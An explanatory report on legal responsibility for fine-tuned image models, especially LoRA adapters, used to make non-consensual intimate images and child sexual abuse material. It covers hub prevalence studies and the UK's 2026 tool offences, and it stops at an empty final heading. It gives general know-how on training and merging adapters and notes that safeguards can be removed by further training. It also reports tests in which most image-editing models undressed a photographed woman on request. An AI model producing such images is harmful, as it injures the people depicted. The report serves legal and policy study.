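# Legal responsibility for harmful fine-tuned models on model-sharing platforms

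## What is a harmful fine-tune, and who is involved in putting one online?

A harmful fine-tune is an AI model that someone has adapted for an abusive purpose, such as making sexual images of children, or of real people who never agreed to them. People share the adapted files on public websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where visitors can download them and sometimes run them in a browser. Several parties are involved in producing an image: the company that released the original model, the person who adapted it, the company that runs the website, and the person who typed the request. Which of them is legally responsible for the image depends on the country's law and on how the files work.

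### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. To train this type of model, software adds random noise to a picture and then adjusts the model until it can recover a clean image from the noise, using the description as a guide. This process produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights has the model.

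Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers. Users of such a closed model send prompts over the internet, and the developer can refuse a prompt, filter a picture or shut an account. Other developers publish the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. Users can then run and alter the model on a home computer without the developer's oversight, as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Users can also run it without the filters. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open models, nobody can recall weights after publication, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

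Fine-tuning means taking an existing model, called the base model, and continuing its training on a smaller collection of data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who trains a model on images of cows to get better pictures of livestock. If the training images are instead photographs of one woman, the model can generate images of her in places she has never been and in situations nobody ever photographed.

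### LoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less computing power and storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models, and users of image models later adopted it.

A model's weights form a series of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To fine-tune one such grid, W, is to add a second grid of corrections to it. Hu and colleagues supposed that the corrections for any one task have a fairly simple structure, simple enough that two thin grids, B and A, can produce them when multiplied together. The adapted grid is then

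W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The person doing the training chooses a small value for r, which is called the rank. Training changes B and A but not W. B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is also zero and the adapter has no effect at first.

A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. Hu and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with GPT-3, a language model of 175 billion weights. They used rank 4 and adapted only some of the grids, which shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hawkins and colleagues report that making an adapter for an image model can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, so an individual without much expertise can do it.

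The most important fact in law is that an adapter cannot be used without the original model. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that using the adapted model still requires the 350-gigabyte original. BA is a set of corrections to W, so someone who downloads only an adapter cannot make a picture with it. An unrelated base model will not work either. According to Civitai's developer guide *Generating images (text-to-image)*, the site's server rejects a LoRA that belongs to a different model family from the full model, or checkpoint, that the user has chosen.

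Every image made with an adapter depends on at least two files, often by different authors. There may be more than two, because Civitai lets users apply up to five LoRAs to one checkpoint. A real person's likeness may come from one file and the ability to generate nudity from another, whose author has never heard of that person. This makes it hard to attribute the image to any one file.

An adapter's dependence on a base model is easy to remove. Anyone who has both files can add BA to W once and save the sum as a full-sized model that works alone. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since the merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) therefore collected both full checkpoints and LoRA adapters for *Monet*, a survey of harmful image models on eight websites. If a legislature banned only complete models or only adapters, merging the two files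 would be enough to change whether the model was lawful.

### What a model hub does

A model hub is a website where users upload, find and download models. It may do three things with a file, which are worth distinguishing because a rule that protects a company for one of them does not necessarily protect it for the others.

A model-sharing platform may store the model file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes folders that keep every version of what a user uploads, and anyone can download from public folders.

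The platform may also help people find the file. Uploaders on Hugging Face write a model card, a page that describes the model, and can name the base model in it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site uses this to infer whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a "quantized" (compressed) copy, and visitors can list everything that others have derived from a given base model. Civitai's *AIR identifiers* explains that the site gives each file an identifier that records its model family and type. The uploader supplies much of the information, but the company builds the categories and the search. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, argues that developers create models, but the platforms that distribute them bear the main responsibility for how accessible they are.

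Finally, the hub may run the file for visitors. With a hosted generator, a visitor picks a model, types a prompt and gets a picture without downloading anything. On Civitai, the visitor pays in Buzz, the site's own currency. The company's role is then quite different from storing files, because it receives the prompt, can stop the job (the general notes in Civitai's *Recipes* mention requests that content moderation has blocked), and delivers the image. However, according to Civitai's *Introduction* to its generation service, the system offers each job to several suppliers, including Google, ByteDance and Civitai's own machines, so the hub may take the order while another company does the computing.

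In practice, a site may perform only some of these functions. CivArchive, one of the sites in the survey by Wang and colleagues, mostly holds descriptions of models and links to files on other sites, so it helps people find models that it does not store. GitHub, the large site for sharing software, stored models in November 2023 but did not run them, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a legal and political study of hubs. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* also describes GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned in 2022 on posts from a notoriously hateful forum and uploaded to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed to keep storing the file, with more warnings, if Kilcher switched off the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access to the file altogether.

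Civitai also offers a service that fits none of the three. It will train a LoRA for a fee on a data set that the customer supplies, as its *Recipes* describe. A hub that does this helps make the file, so it is harder for the hub to claim that it only holds what others have made.

### Two kinds of unlawful image

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic images, made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses its own term, AI-generated NCII, for both the images and the acts of making them, distributing them, and demanding money under threat of doing either.

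Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that depicts or otherwise represents the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Countries differ on whether the legal definition covers wholly synthetic pictures, though the international police organisation INTERPOL lists AI-generated material among the forms of technology-facilitated child sexual abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) disputes the argument that such pictures do less harm because no child was present. It describes how real children suffer from them: offenders make images of children who had never been abused, make new images of known survivors, and use AI in grooming and sexual extortion.

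The older terms for both have fallen out of favour. Ding and colleagues report that campaigners object to "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent and legitimacy. ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025), which summarises guidance from an international working group on child protection, rejects "child pornography" outright. Some statutes still contain the old terms.

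Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) overlap when the victim is a real child. Material is NCII only if it depicts an identifiable person who did not consent. Consent is irrelevant to CSAM because a child cannot give it, and some legal systems treat material as CSAM even if it depicts no identifiable child.

### An example

Developer A releases an open-weight image model. B collects photographs of V, a private person, trains a LoRA on them and uploads it to a hub, C. C hosts the file, shows it in search results and offers a hosted generator. D finds the file, runs it on C's generator and makes sexual images of V. In a variant of the case, V is a child.

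If the photographs were ordinary ones from V's social media account, each party has something to say in its own defence. A has never heard of V and released a model with many lawful uses. B made no sexual image and may argue that the file only draws a face. C did not write the model, train the adapter or choose the prompt. D chose the prompt and has the weakest excuse, but is also the person V is least likely to be able to identify. If D had downloaded both files and run them at home, C would still have supplied the files but would have had no part in making the images. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, takes account of this difference by distinguishing a model that its developer has published for download from one that runs as a hosted service.

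Several American states have made it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images, but Ding and colleagues found no clear or consistent definition of who in the supply chain counts as the "creator". The word seems to fit D most naturally, but a prosecutor could argue for C, whose generator produced the file, and perhaps for B.

"Responsible" also has more than one meaning. Criminal responsibility means that the state prosecutes and a court may impose a fine or prison. The prosecution must usually prove a state of mind, for instance that B intended the file for sexual images or knew that others would use it that way. Civil responsibility means that V sues for compensation or for an order to take the file down. In the United States and the United Kingdom, she generally need only show that her account is more likely true than not. Regulatory responsibility lies mostly with companies. A public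 authority, such as the British communications regulator Ofcom, checks whether they carry out duties like assessing risks or handling complaints, and it can fine a company that neglects them even if no victim comes forward. One upload may lead to all three kinds of responsibility, but a hub may also be safe from a lawsuit by V and still be fined by a regulator.

The main dispute is often over how much a party must have known or intended. Gorwa and Veale distinguish a model's intended uses, its known misuses, and uses that are merely possible or likely. They match these to three legal standards: intent, knowledge, and strict liability, which requires no proof of any state of mind. In the example, a title or description that advertises nude pictures of V would be evidence of B's intent, and a complaint from V would give C knowledge. For A, there is at first only the possibility that someone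 would do what B and D did.

### Content, tool or product

B's LoRA doesn't fit cleanly into any of the legal categories for things that people publish, use and sell, which were developed long before anyone shared a model file.

The file might be content, like a photograph. Gorwa and Veale find this persuasive for models that have memorised parts of their training data and will reproduce them when prompted. Such a model resembles a compressed archive, and few people would argue that compressing an illegal picture makes it legal. The argument is weaker for B's file, because the training data contained no sexual picture of V and D's images are new. Gorwa and Veale leave open when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could produce. It might be when someone supplies the prompt with the model, or as soon as the model is able to produce the image. If the file is content, C looks like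 any other host of other people's uploads, and any liability typically begins when it receives a complaint and does nothing.

A fine-tuned model might instead be a tool. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user protested that "a model is a tool". That is not always a good defence, since legislatures have long punished people who make or supply equipment for forgery and other crimes, even if nobody uses it. The difficulty is telling a criminal tool from an ordinary one. A's model has many innocent uses. B's has far fewer, but V could have trained an identical file for her own amusement, so the weights alone cannot show which kind of tool it is.

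The fine-tune might instead be a product, in which case its supplier has duties before any harm occurs, largely regardless of intent. This fits A, a company that releases a model under its own name, better than it fits B, who gives away a small file. It could also apply to C. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Gorwa and Veale thought that hubs might count as "distributors" under it, and warned that this reading would conflict directly with the rules that shield websites from liability for what their users upload.

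Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have not all made the same choice about whether to treat a model file as content, a tool or a product, and the legal positions of A, B and C depend on that choice.

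## How many harmful fine-tunes are hosted, and what are they used for?

At the end of 2024, Civitai hosted roughly 34,000 models that imitate identifiable people, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. This is the best measure of harmful fine-tunes on public hubs, but it is indirect. Someone may download a model of a real woman and never make a sexual image of her, and a model that is used to make such images may have an innocent title. Evidence about use comes mainly from the requests people type into hosted tools and the illegal images found online.

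### Models of real people

The count of 34,000 is based on the searchable tags that uploaders can attach to models on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues used the site's API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022, and four in five were LoRAs. A first look suggested that nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of one person, usually named in the title, so the team treated the whole set as "deepfake" models. The count would include any wrongly tagged models and miss models of real people whose uploaders left the tag off.

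*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a different method and found almost the same number. It covers 231,252 models and about 40.6 million images that users had posted to Civitai by the end of 2024. The site's data includes a "person of interest" flag for models of real individuals, which appeared on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters, or 15.27%. Both totals describe the same website over the same two years, so adding them together would count most of the models twice. The similar totals are some evidence that neither label is badly wrong.

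Some of the people depicted are not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models that Hawkins and colleagues collected also had an Instagram tag, 504 had a YouTube tag and 317 had a Twitch tag. One model depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. To identify the targets, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and ran them through three language models. They kept an entry only if at least two of the three gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After they merged duplicates, 8,243 people remained. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The language models can recognise only people with a public record, so the list would not include private people like V, from the earlier example, and the number of such people who had a model on Civitai is unknown.

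A fairly small community made these files. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one. About half of those had uploaded exactly one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Tips do not seem to have been the main motive, since all the models together had earned about 1.5 million Buzz, worth roughly $1,500. Downloads were much less concentrated than uploads. The hundred most popular models account for about 1.4 million downloads, a tenth of the total, and the other 34,000 or so average nearly 400 each, so removing those hundred would leave most of the downloads in place.

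Uploads were also accelerating when the data ended. Users added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. The team noticed a jump in August of that year, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator. By December, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs in their Civitai data imitated a real person. Flux may have caused the growth, but the timing doesn't prove it.

These figures predate Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face had hosted few such models before then. In late 2024, Hawkins and colleagues searched both sites for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux and found 197 models of real people on Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 on Civitai.

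### How many are for sexual images?

The often-quoted figure that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from that two-hub search, not from the set of 34,439. Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, discarded the rarely downloaded ones, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people appeared to be women. Most models in the larger set have neither a "female" nor a "male" tag, so the proportion can't be calculated from the tags. It is probably similar, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in that set depicted women.

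Sexual purpose is much harder to establish. In the larger set, 4,998 models (14.5%) had the tag "sexy", 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). Of the roughly 2,080 models that the team read by hand, 257 (about 12%) counted as both a model of a real person and a sexual model, usually because the person named works in pornography. A tag like "sexy" is weak evidence that someone intended to make non-consensual intimate images. Tags may also undercount sexual models, because Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders who wanted to keep their files online had good reason to leave out the words the researchers were looking for. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so it could not check what any of the files would produce.

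More basically, labels understate the problem because the likeness and the nudity can come from separate files. Wagner and Cetinic's list of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai includes one whose name refers to "nudifying" people, with 363,060 downloads, and several devoted to female anatomy. None of these has to depict a real person, so a search for models that are both sexual and deepfakes would miss them. It would also miss the innocuous likeness models that people combine with them.

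Wagner and Cetinic report that the "not safe for work" share of images posted to Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai sorts images into five ratings modelled on film classifications, and the study's breakdown by gender counts all images above the lowest rating as unsafe for work, including many that are merely suggestive. The site assigns ratings partly with automatic classifiers, which misjudge pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. Many of the images are drawings, and uploaders had tagged about a third of all models "anime". The trend shows that sexual and suggestive material came to dominate Civitai's public gallery, but it is a poor guide to the amount of NCII, because the rules barred users from posting sexual images of real people there and the data don't include images that people make at home.

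Wagner and Cetinic also searched the 40,000 most downloaded models for the captions that described their training images, which LoRA files sometimes retain. Of the models with readable captions, about half contained at least one sexual term, 5.6% contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% contained the word "rape". Uploaders did not necessarily choose these words, because many people caption their images with automatic tagging software. The most popular taggers take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many explicit labels. Captions are therefore better evidence of what a program detected in the training images than of what the uploader meant the model to do.

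### What it costs to make one

Anyone who cannot find a model of a particular person can train one. Hawkins and colleagues report that this can take only 20 images and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They took these figures from online sources rather than an experiment. The number of images comes from uploaders' own descriptions and a Civitai guide that recommends 20 to 30, and the time comes from a YouTube tutorial. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images, and most home computers have less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

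Even if training took ten times as long as the tutorial advertises, it would take only two and a half hours. Deleting a model of V from a hub makes it harder for strangers to find, but anyone with her photographs and a suitable computer can train a replacement the same evening.

### What people ask hosted tools to do

Only one study has observed requests directly. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies, examined Hugging Face Spaces, particularly those that edit pictures visitors upload. Spaces are small applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. The study gives an idea of what people want from such tools when nobody stops them, but it doesn't add to the count of harmful fine-tunes because it covers hosted tools, most of them general-purpose.

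The first part was an audit of source code. On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produce images or video for any check on inputs or outputs. Only 3% of these Spaces checked outputs, and none checked inputs. A letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress puts the number of Spaces at nearly 500, so about 15 had any safeguard. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. It also could detect only safeguards written by a Space's author, and would miss any refusals that a developer had trained into the model that the Space runs.

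Training of that kind was uncommon. The researchers took the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces and prompted each, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in a photograph, which was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine complied. The test was small and used only one picture, and the other two models might have complied with a cleverer prompt, which the researchers did not try. But it shows that users of these popular tools don't need a special fine-tune to make an intimate image from an ordinary photograph.

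For the last part, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces, with names and descriptions that did not suggest sexual use. Visitors who submitted a picture and a request received an error message, and the researchers kept the request. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Their report gives the results as percentages of percentages, which are converted to approximate numbers below.

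| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of submissions | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a pictured person | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where the person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 5% |

The researchers used Google's Gemma 4, an AI model, to sort the submissions. They checked a subset by hand but do not publish an error rate. Gemma would have had to misclassify hundreds of requests to meaningfully change the top row, but even a low error rate could inflate the bottom one. If Gemma had mistaken an adult for a child in only 2% of the other 736 sexual requests, those errors would account for about 15 of the 53 requests in the bottom row.

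The study also covered only a week, and a few persistent visitors may have written a large share of the 1,081 submissions. The researchers cannot tell, because they deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses. The error message may have increased repeat submissions, since someone who gets no picture is likely to reword the request and try again, and the reworded version would count as a new submission. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. Spaces that do advertise themselves that way plausibly receive a higher proportion. It is less clear whether the figure is too low for ordinary image editors in general, since a handful of new Spaces may attract unusual visitors.

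The greatest uncertainty for legal purposes is whether the people in the pictures are real. Recognisable public figures made up 3.6% of requests, or about 39. The researchers describe most of the others as regular people but say they do not know how many were real and how many were AI-generated. They later write that users were very probably trying to make images of real people without consent. This may well be right, because someone who wants a sexual image of nobody in particular can describe one and has little need to upload a clothed photograph. Still, the data does not show how many of the requests were for NCII.

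In a Joint Economic Committee letter to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan cited *WIRED* reporting that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company also reportedly maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what it had tried and how many Spaces it had removed. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), in a 5 August update to its web page, describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those able to produce NCII. The prototype does not refute the company's position, because finding dangerous tools is easier than screening every request, but it suggests that the company could do something short of filtering everything.

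### Child sexual abuse material

Studies of public hubs reveal little about models for making CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai or Hugging Face designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and cite Civitai's announcement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation legally permitted to search for and assess CSAM.

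Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the videos in Category A, the most serious of three classes in British sentencing guidelines, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos they saw that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex. Analysts found more AI images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

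These counts depend partly on where analysts looked. Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata shows it, and the best synthetic images now pass for photographs, so some have probably been counted as ordinary CSAM. Nor can analysts see material that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted networks. The totals are therefore best taken as minimums. The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 is so large that changes in searching are unlikely to explain it, and it fits the analysts' account of how quickly video generators improved.

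The foundation attributes much of the spread of this material to LoRAs because they are cheap to train, small enough to share easily, and usable offline. In December 2025, its analysts counted 202 models on one dark web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars. Others generated particular sexual acts, or anatomy for a given age group. The analysts had earlier seen one offender share links to models of 128 victims. They have also documented free LoRAs trained on abuse images of a survivor they call Olivia, who is now in her twenties. In a case like hers, the training data is illegal, which makes the file harder to defend than B's LoRA in the earlier example.

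Offenders have practical reasons to prefer models they can run at home. Internet Watch Foundation analysts have seen members of dark web forums warn each other against commercial online generators because the companies might keep records, and some forums ban people who use them. These forums are different from model hubs such as Civitai, and the foundation does not trace where their users got their base models. Since a LoRA only works with a base model, many of the base models probably came from ordinary public releases, perhaps through an ordinary hub. The hub would then have supplied a general-purpose model with lawful uses, which is very different to regulate from a model made to depict an abused child.

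LoRAs may also become less important. According to the foundation, some newer models can produce a convincing likeness of a specific child from one reference picture, with no extra training, and one offender it quotes was already getting good results without LoRAs. The Hugging Face test suggests the same for adults. If this continues, counting harmful fine-tunes will measure less and less of the problem.

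### From downloads to abuse

No study has traced a model from its download on a hub to its use against a victim. A person who downloads a LoRA of an actress may make thousands of sexual images with it, make a film poster, or never open the file. One collector may account for hundreds of downloads. Download totals also omit copies that users share privately. The 61% of Hugging Face requests that sexualised a pictured person can't meaningfully be applied to Civitai's 15 million downloads, because the two figures concern different tools, websites and years.

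It is also unclear how much abuse depends on model-sharing hubs. "Nudify" websites and apps will digitally undress the person in a photograph for a few cents, and their customers never handle a model file. Large commercial services can cause harm on a similar scale. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a *Guardian* report of a study which estimated that xAI's Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Victims' reports do not show which kind of tool was used either. About 21% of the reports that young people in the UK made to Report Remove, a service for getting sexual images of under-18s taken down, involved altered pictures, but that category covers every kind of digital manipulation, with or without AI.

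The best evidence that hubs matter comes from video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined AI videos in circulation and discussions on online forums, and concluded that a small number of models, including the open-weight Wan 2.x family, produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI video, and that a few platforms, including Civitai, distribute most of the variants. This finding covers sexual video in general, much of which may not depict real people. Hubs and apps are also hard to separate, because the operator of a nudify app can download an open-weight model and a few adapters from a hub and charge people to use them. Until someone establishes which models those apps run, nobody can estimate how much abuse would stop if the hubs removed every harmful fine-tune they host.

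## When is it a crime to make or share the model itself?

English law already made it a crime to make, possess or share an indecent image of a child, including one generated with AI, but it did not specifically cover the models offenders use to make such images. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published on 11 May 2026, acknowledged that models fine-tuned for this purpose were "not currently illegal".

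The Act closes that gap with two tool offences, which punish people for making or supplying the means of producing certain images even if nobody ever produces one. It adds both to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, where section 46A covers sexual images of children and section 66I covers intimate images of adults.

### Child sexual abuse image-generators

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which inserts section 46A, makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The factsheet's summary leaves out making, but the statute includes it.

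A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a LoRA file qualifies. The LoRA that B trained in the earlier example probably counts even though it can't produce a picture without A's base model, because the offence extends to things for "facilitating the creation of" the images. An adapter that adds a child's likeness or a sexual act to a base model facilitates their creation.

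The offence covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. Pseudo-photographs are images that look like photographs, however they were made. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers "prohibited images", which include some drawings and cartoons. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so an adapter made solely for abusive drawings could be criminal in England but fall outside the offence in Scotland.

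A's base model also facilitates the images, since the LoRA is useless without it. But A is protected because the offence requires that someone made or adapted the model *for use* in creating them, and the ability to produce them is not enough. Parliament drew the same distinction in section 111, on safety testing, which separates whether a technology "may have been made or adapted for use" in creating prohibited material from whether it "may be used" to create it. A general image model with no abusive purpose fits only the second description. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That is a fair prediction for ordinary developers, but the Act does not exempt developers, and a company that trained a model to create such images would be guilty.

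Section 46A doesn't specify a state of mind for making or adapting. However, "for use" implies a purpose, and English courts generally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly provided otherwise. The prosecution would therefore probably have to prove that B meant the file to be used to make abusive images.

A person who possesses or supplies a file that someone made or adapted for abusive images is guilty unless they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. They need not share the maker's purpose, so a collector who knows what the file does and keeps it out of curiosity commits the offence. Late government amendments adjusted this wording, and the Home Office minister Lord Hanson described them to the House of Lords as "minor drafting changes" (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Extracts*, 2026).

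A person who receives such a file without asking for it has a defence to possession if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people who act to prevent or investigate crime. Internet services have separate rules for files that they store unknowingly. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months becomes subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. Company directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to or connived at the offence. British nationals and companies can also commit the offence abroad.

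Suppose V, the person depicted, is a child. If B trained the LoRA on abuse images or advertised it for sexual use, its purpose would be easy to prove. If B used ordinary photographs and a neutral title, the prosecution would need other evidence, such as B's messages, the sample images, or the forum where B shared the file. D, the user, commits the possession offence by knowingly downloading an abusive LoRA, even if D never uses it. If D instead runs the LoRA on a hub's hosted generator, D probably does not possess a generator, but making the abuse image is a crime under the older law.

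The hardest case involves two files, neither of which was made to produce abusive images. D might download one that reproduces a child actor's likeness, which a fan made for film posters, and an adapter for adult nudity. If D merged them into one model to make abusive images, D would be making or adapting a thing within section 46A. It is less clear whether loading both at once, without saving a new file, counts as adapting. That uncertainty would matter mainly if the police caught D before D generated any images.

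The Act covers instructions as well as models. Section 75 extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to guides on creating child sexual abuse images. The factsheet describes one guide, found in May 2023, that taught offenders to train models on their own collections of abuse material.

None of this took effect when the Act passed. Under section 255, provisions start by default on dates the Secretary of State sets by regulations, and on 25 August 2026 the official text still labelled sections 72 and 75 as prospective. Anyone relying on them should check for later regulations. B could not be guilty under section 46A of making a file before the start date, but would commit the possession offence by knowingly keeping it afterwards.

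### Generators of intimate images

The offence on adult images came into force sooner, on 29 June 2026, and applies only in England and Wales. Section 99 of the Act created it by adding sections 66I to 66L to the 2003 Act. On 15 October, the Home Office published guidance for police on those four sections, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so although it may affect whom the police investigate, it does not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

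The first element is making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing", which has the same broad definition as in section 46A. Possession is not included. Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence would capture "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more".

The thing must also be for creating, or facilitating the creation of, "purported intimate images of a person". These are images that look like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but are wholly or partly fabricated. An adapter that produces only cartoons isn't covered because its pictures don't look like photographs. A model that can generate only imaginary people probably isn't covered either, since its pictures are not of any person. As with section 46A, the word "facilitating" means a LoRA can qualify even though it needs a base model.

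The final element is purpose. Parliament's explicit test is whether a reasonable person, taking account of "all the circumstances", would think that the accused made or supplied the thing for use as a generator. B can't avoid meeting this test by claiming a private, innocent motive if everything about the upload suggests otherwise. The circumstances could include the file's name, tags and sample images, B's other uploads, and the site where B posted the file.

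This test helps with a problem from the first section, that the weights of an innocent likeness model and an abusive one can be identical. The court looks at what B did with the file, so its purpose need not be evident from the weights. The case would be strong if B uploaded a LoRA of V called "V undressed", but a prosecutor would have little evidence if B posted it with portraits of V hiking, even if strangers later combined it with a nudity adapter. The maker of that adapter may be in a worse position, because a file advertised for "nudifying" people is for facilitating intimate images of *some* person, and section 66I does not require the maker to have had a particular victim in mind.

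A is safer, because a reasonable person would not normally think that a company released a general image model for use as a generator of intimate images just because it can produce them. The position would change if A had advertised that ability or had trained the model specifically to undress people in photographs. General image editors that undress a woman on a plain request, as most of those tested by Bouchaud and Semenzin did, fall between these cases. A prosecutor could argue that known and widespread misuse is one of "all the circumstances". But the statutory test is what A supplied the model *for*, and a court might well find it insufficient that A failed to prevent misuse.

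Hanson and Levitt wrote that the basic offence applies whether people use the tool to make consensual or non-consensual images. Consent matters to the main defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to create intimate images of a person without that person's consent. An adult performer who sells a LoRA of herself so that customers can make sexual images of her would therefore come within the basic offence, but she would have a good chance of proving the defence because she has agreed to the images that the file is meant to produce.

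The defence is easier to use for a hosted tool than for a downloadable file. The operator of a hosted generator can block prompts, check who is in an uploaded photograph, and close accounts. Someone who publishes weights can't control how a copy is used once it has been downloaded. A court may have to decide whether "all reasonable steps" can ever include publishing the weights of a tool made for intimate images. If not, the defence will be of little use to people who upload such files to hubs.

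D commits no offence under section 66I merely by downloading B's LoRA, but could commit one by training a LoRA. Although ministers wrote that the ban targets designers and suppliers rather than users, "makes or adapts" does not require any plan to share the result. If D trained a LoRA of V at home to generate nude pictures of her, D would be making a generator and could be guilty before producing an image. The maximum sentence is three years. The rules on company managers and British nationals abroad match those for section 46A.

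### Where the two offences differ

| | Child sexual abuse images (section 46A) | Intimate images of adults (section 66I) |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | Covered | Covered |
| Possession | Covered | Not covered |
| Purpose | Someone made or adapted the thing for abusive images | A reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied it for intimate images |
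| Main defence | No knowledge and no cause to suspect (unavailable to makers and adapters) | All reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Where it applies | Whole UK, with a narrower definition of the images in Scotland | England and Wales |
| In force | Not at 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

A model's capability alone is not enough for either offence, but the two tests of purpose can lead to different results when someone passes on a model that another person made. Suppose an offender posts A's ordinary base model unchanged on a forum and recommends using it to undress women. The repost can be a crime under section 66I even though A's original release was not, because the test is the purpose for which the offender supplies the model. Section 46A, the more serious offence, is narrower on this point. It seems not to apply if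 the offender recommends using the model for abusing children, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

A prosecutor would have other options, such as the general offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, but those usually require more proof of what the supplier intended or believed. The gap could also grow if newer models make fine-tuning unnecessary, as the Internet Watch Foundation's findings suggest they may, because there would be fewer of the files that section 46A was designed to cover.

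### Creating or requesting an image

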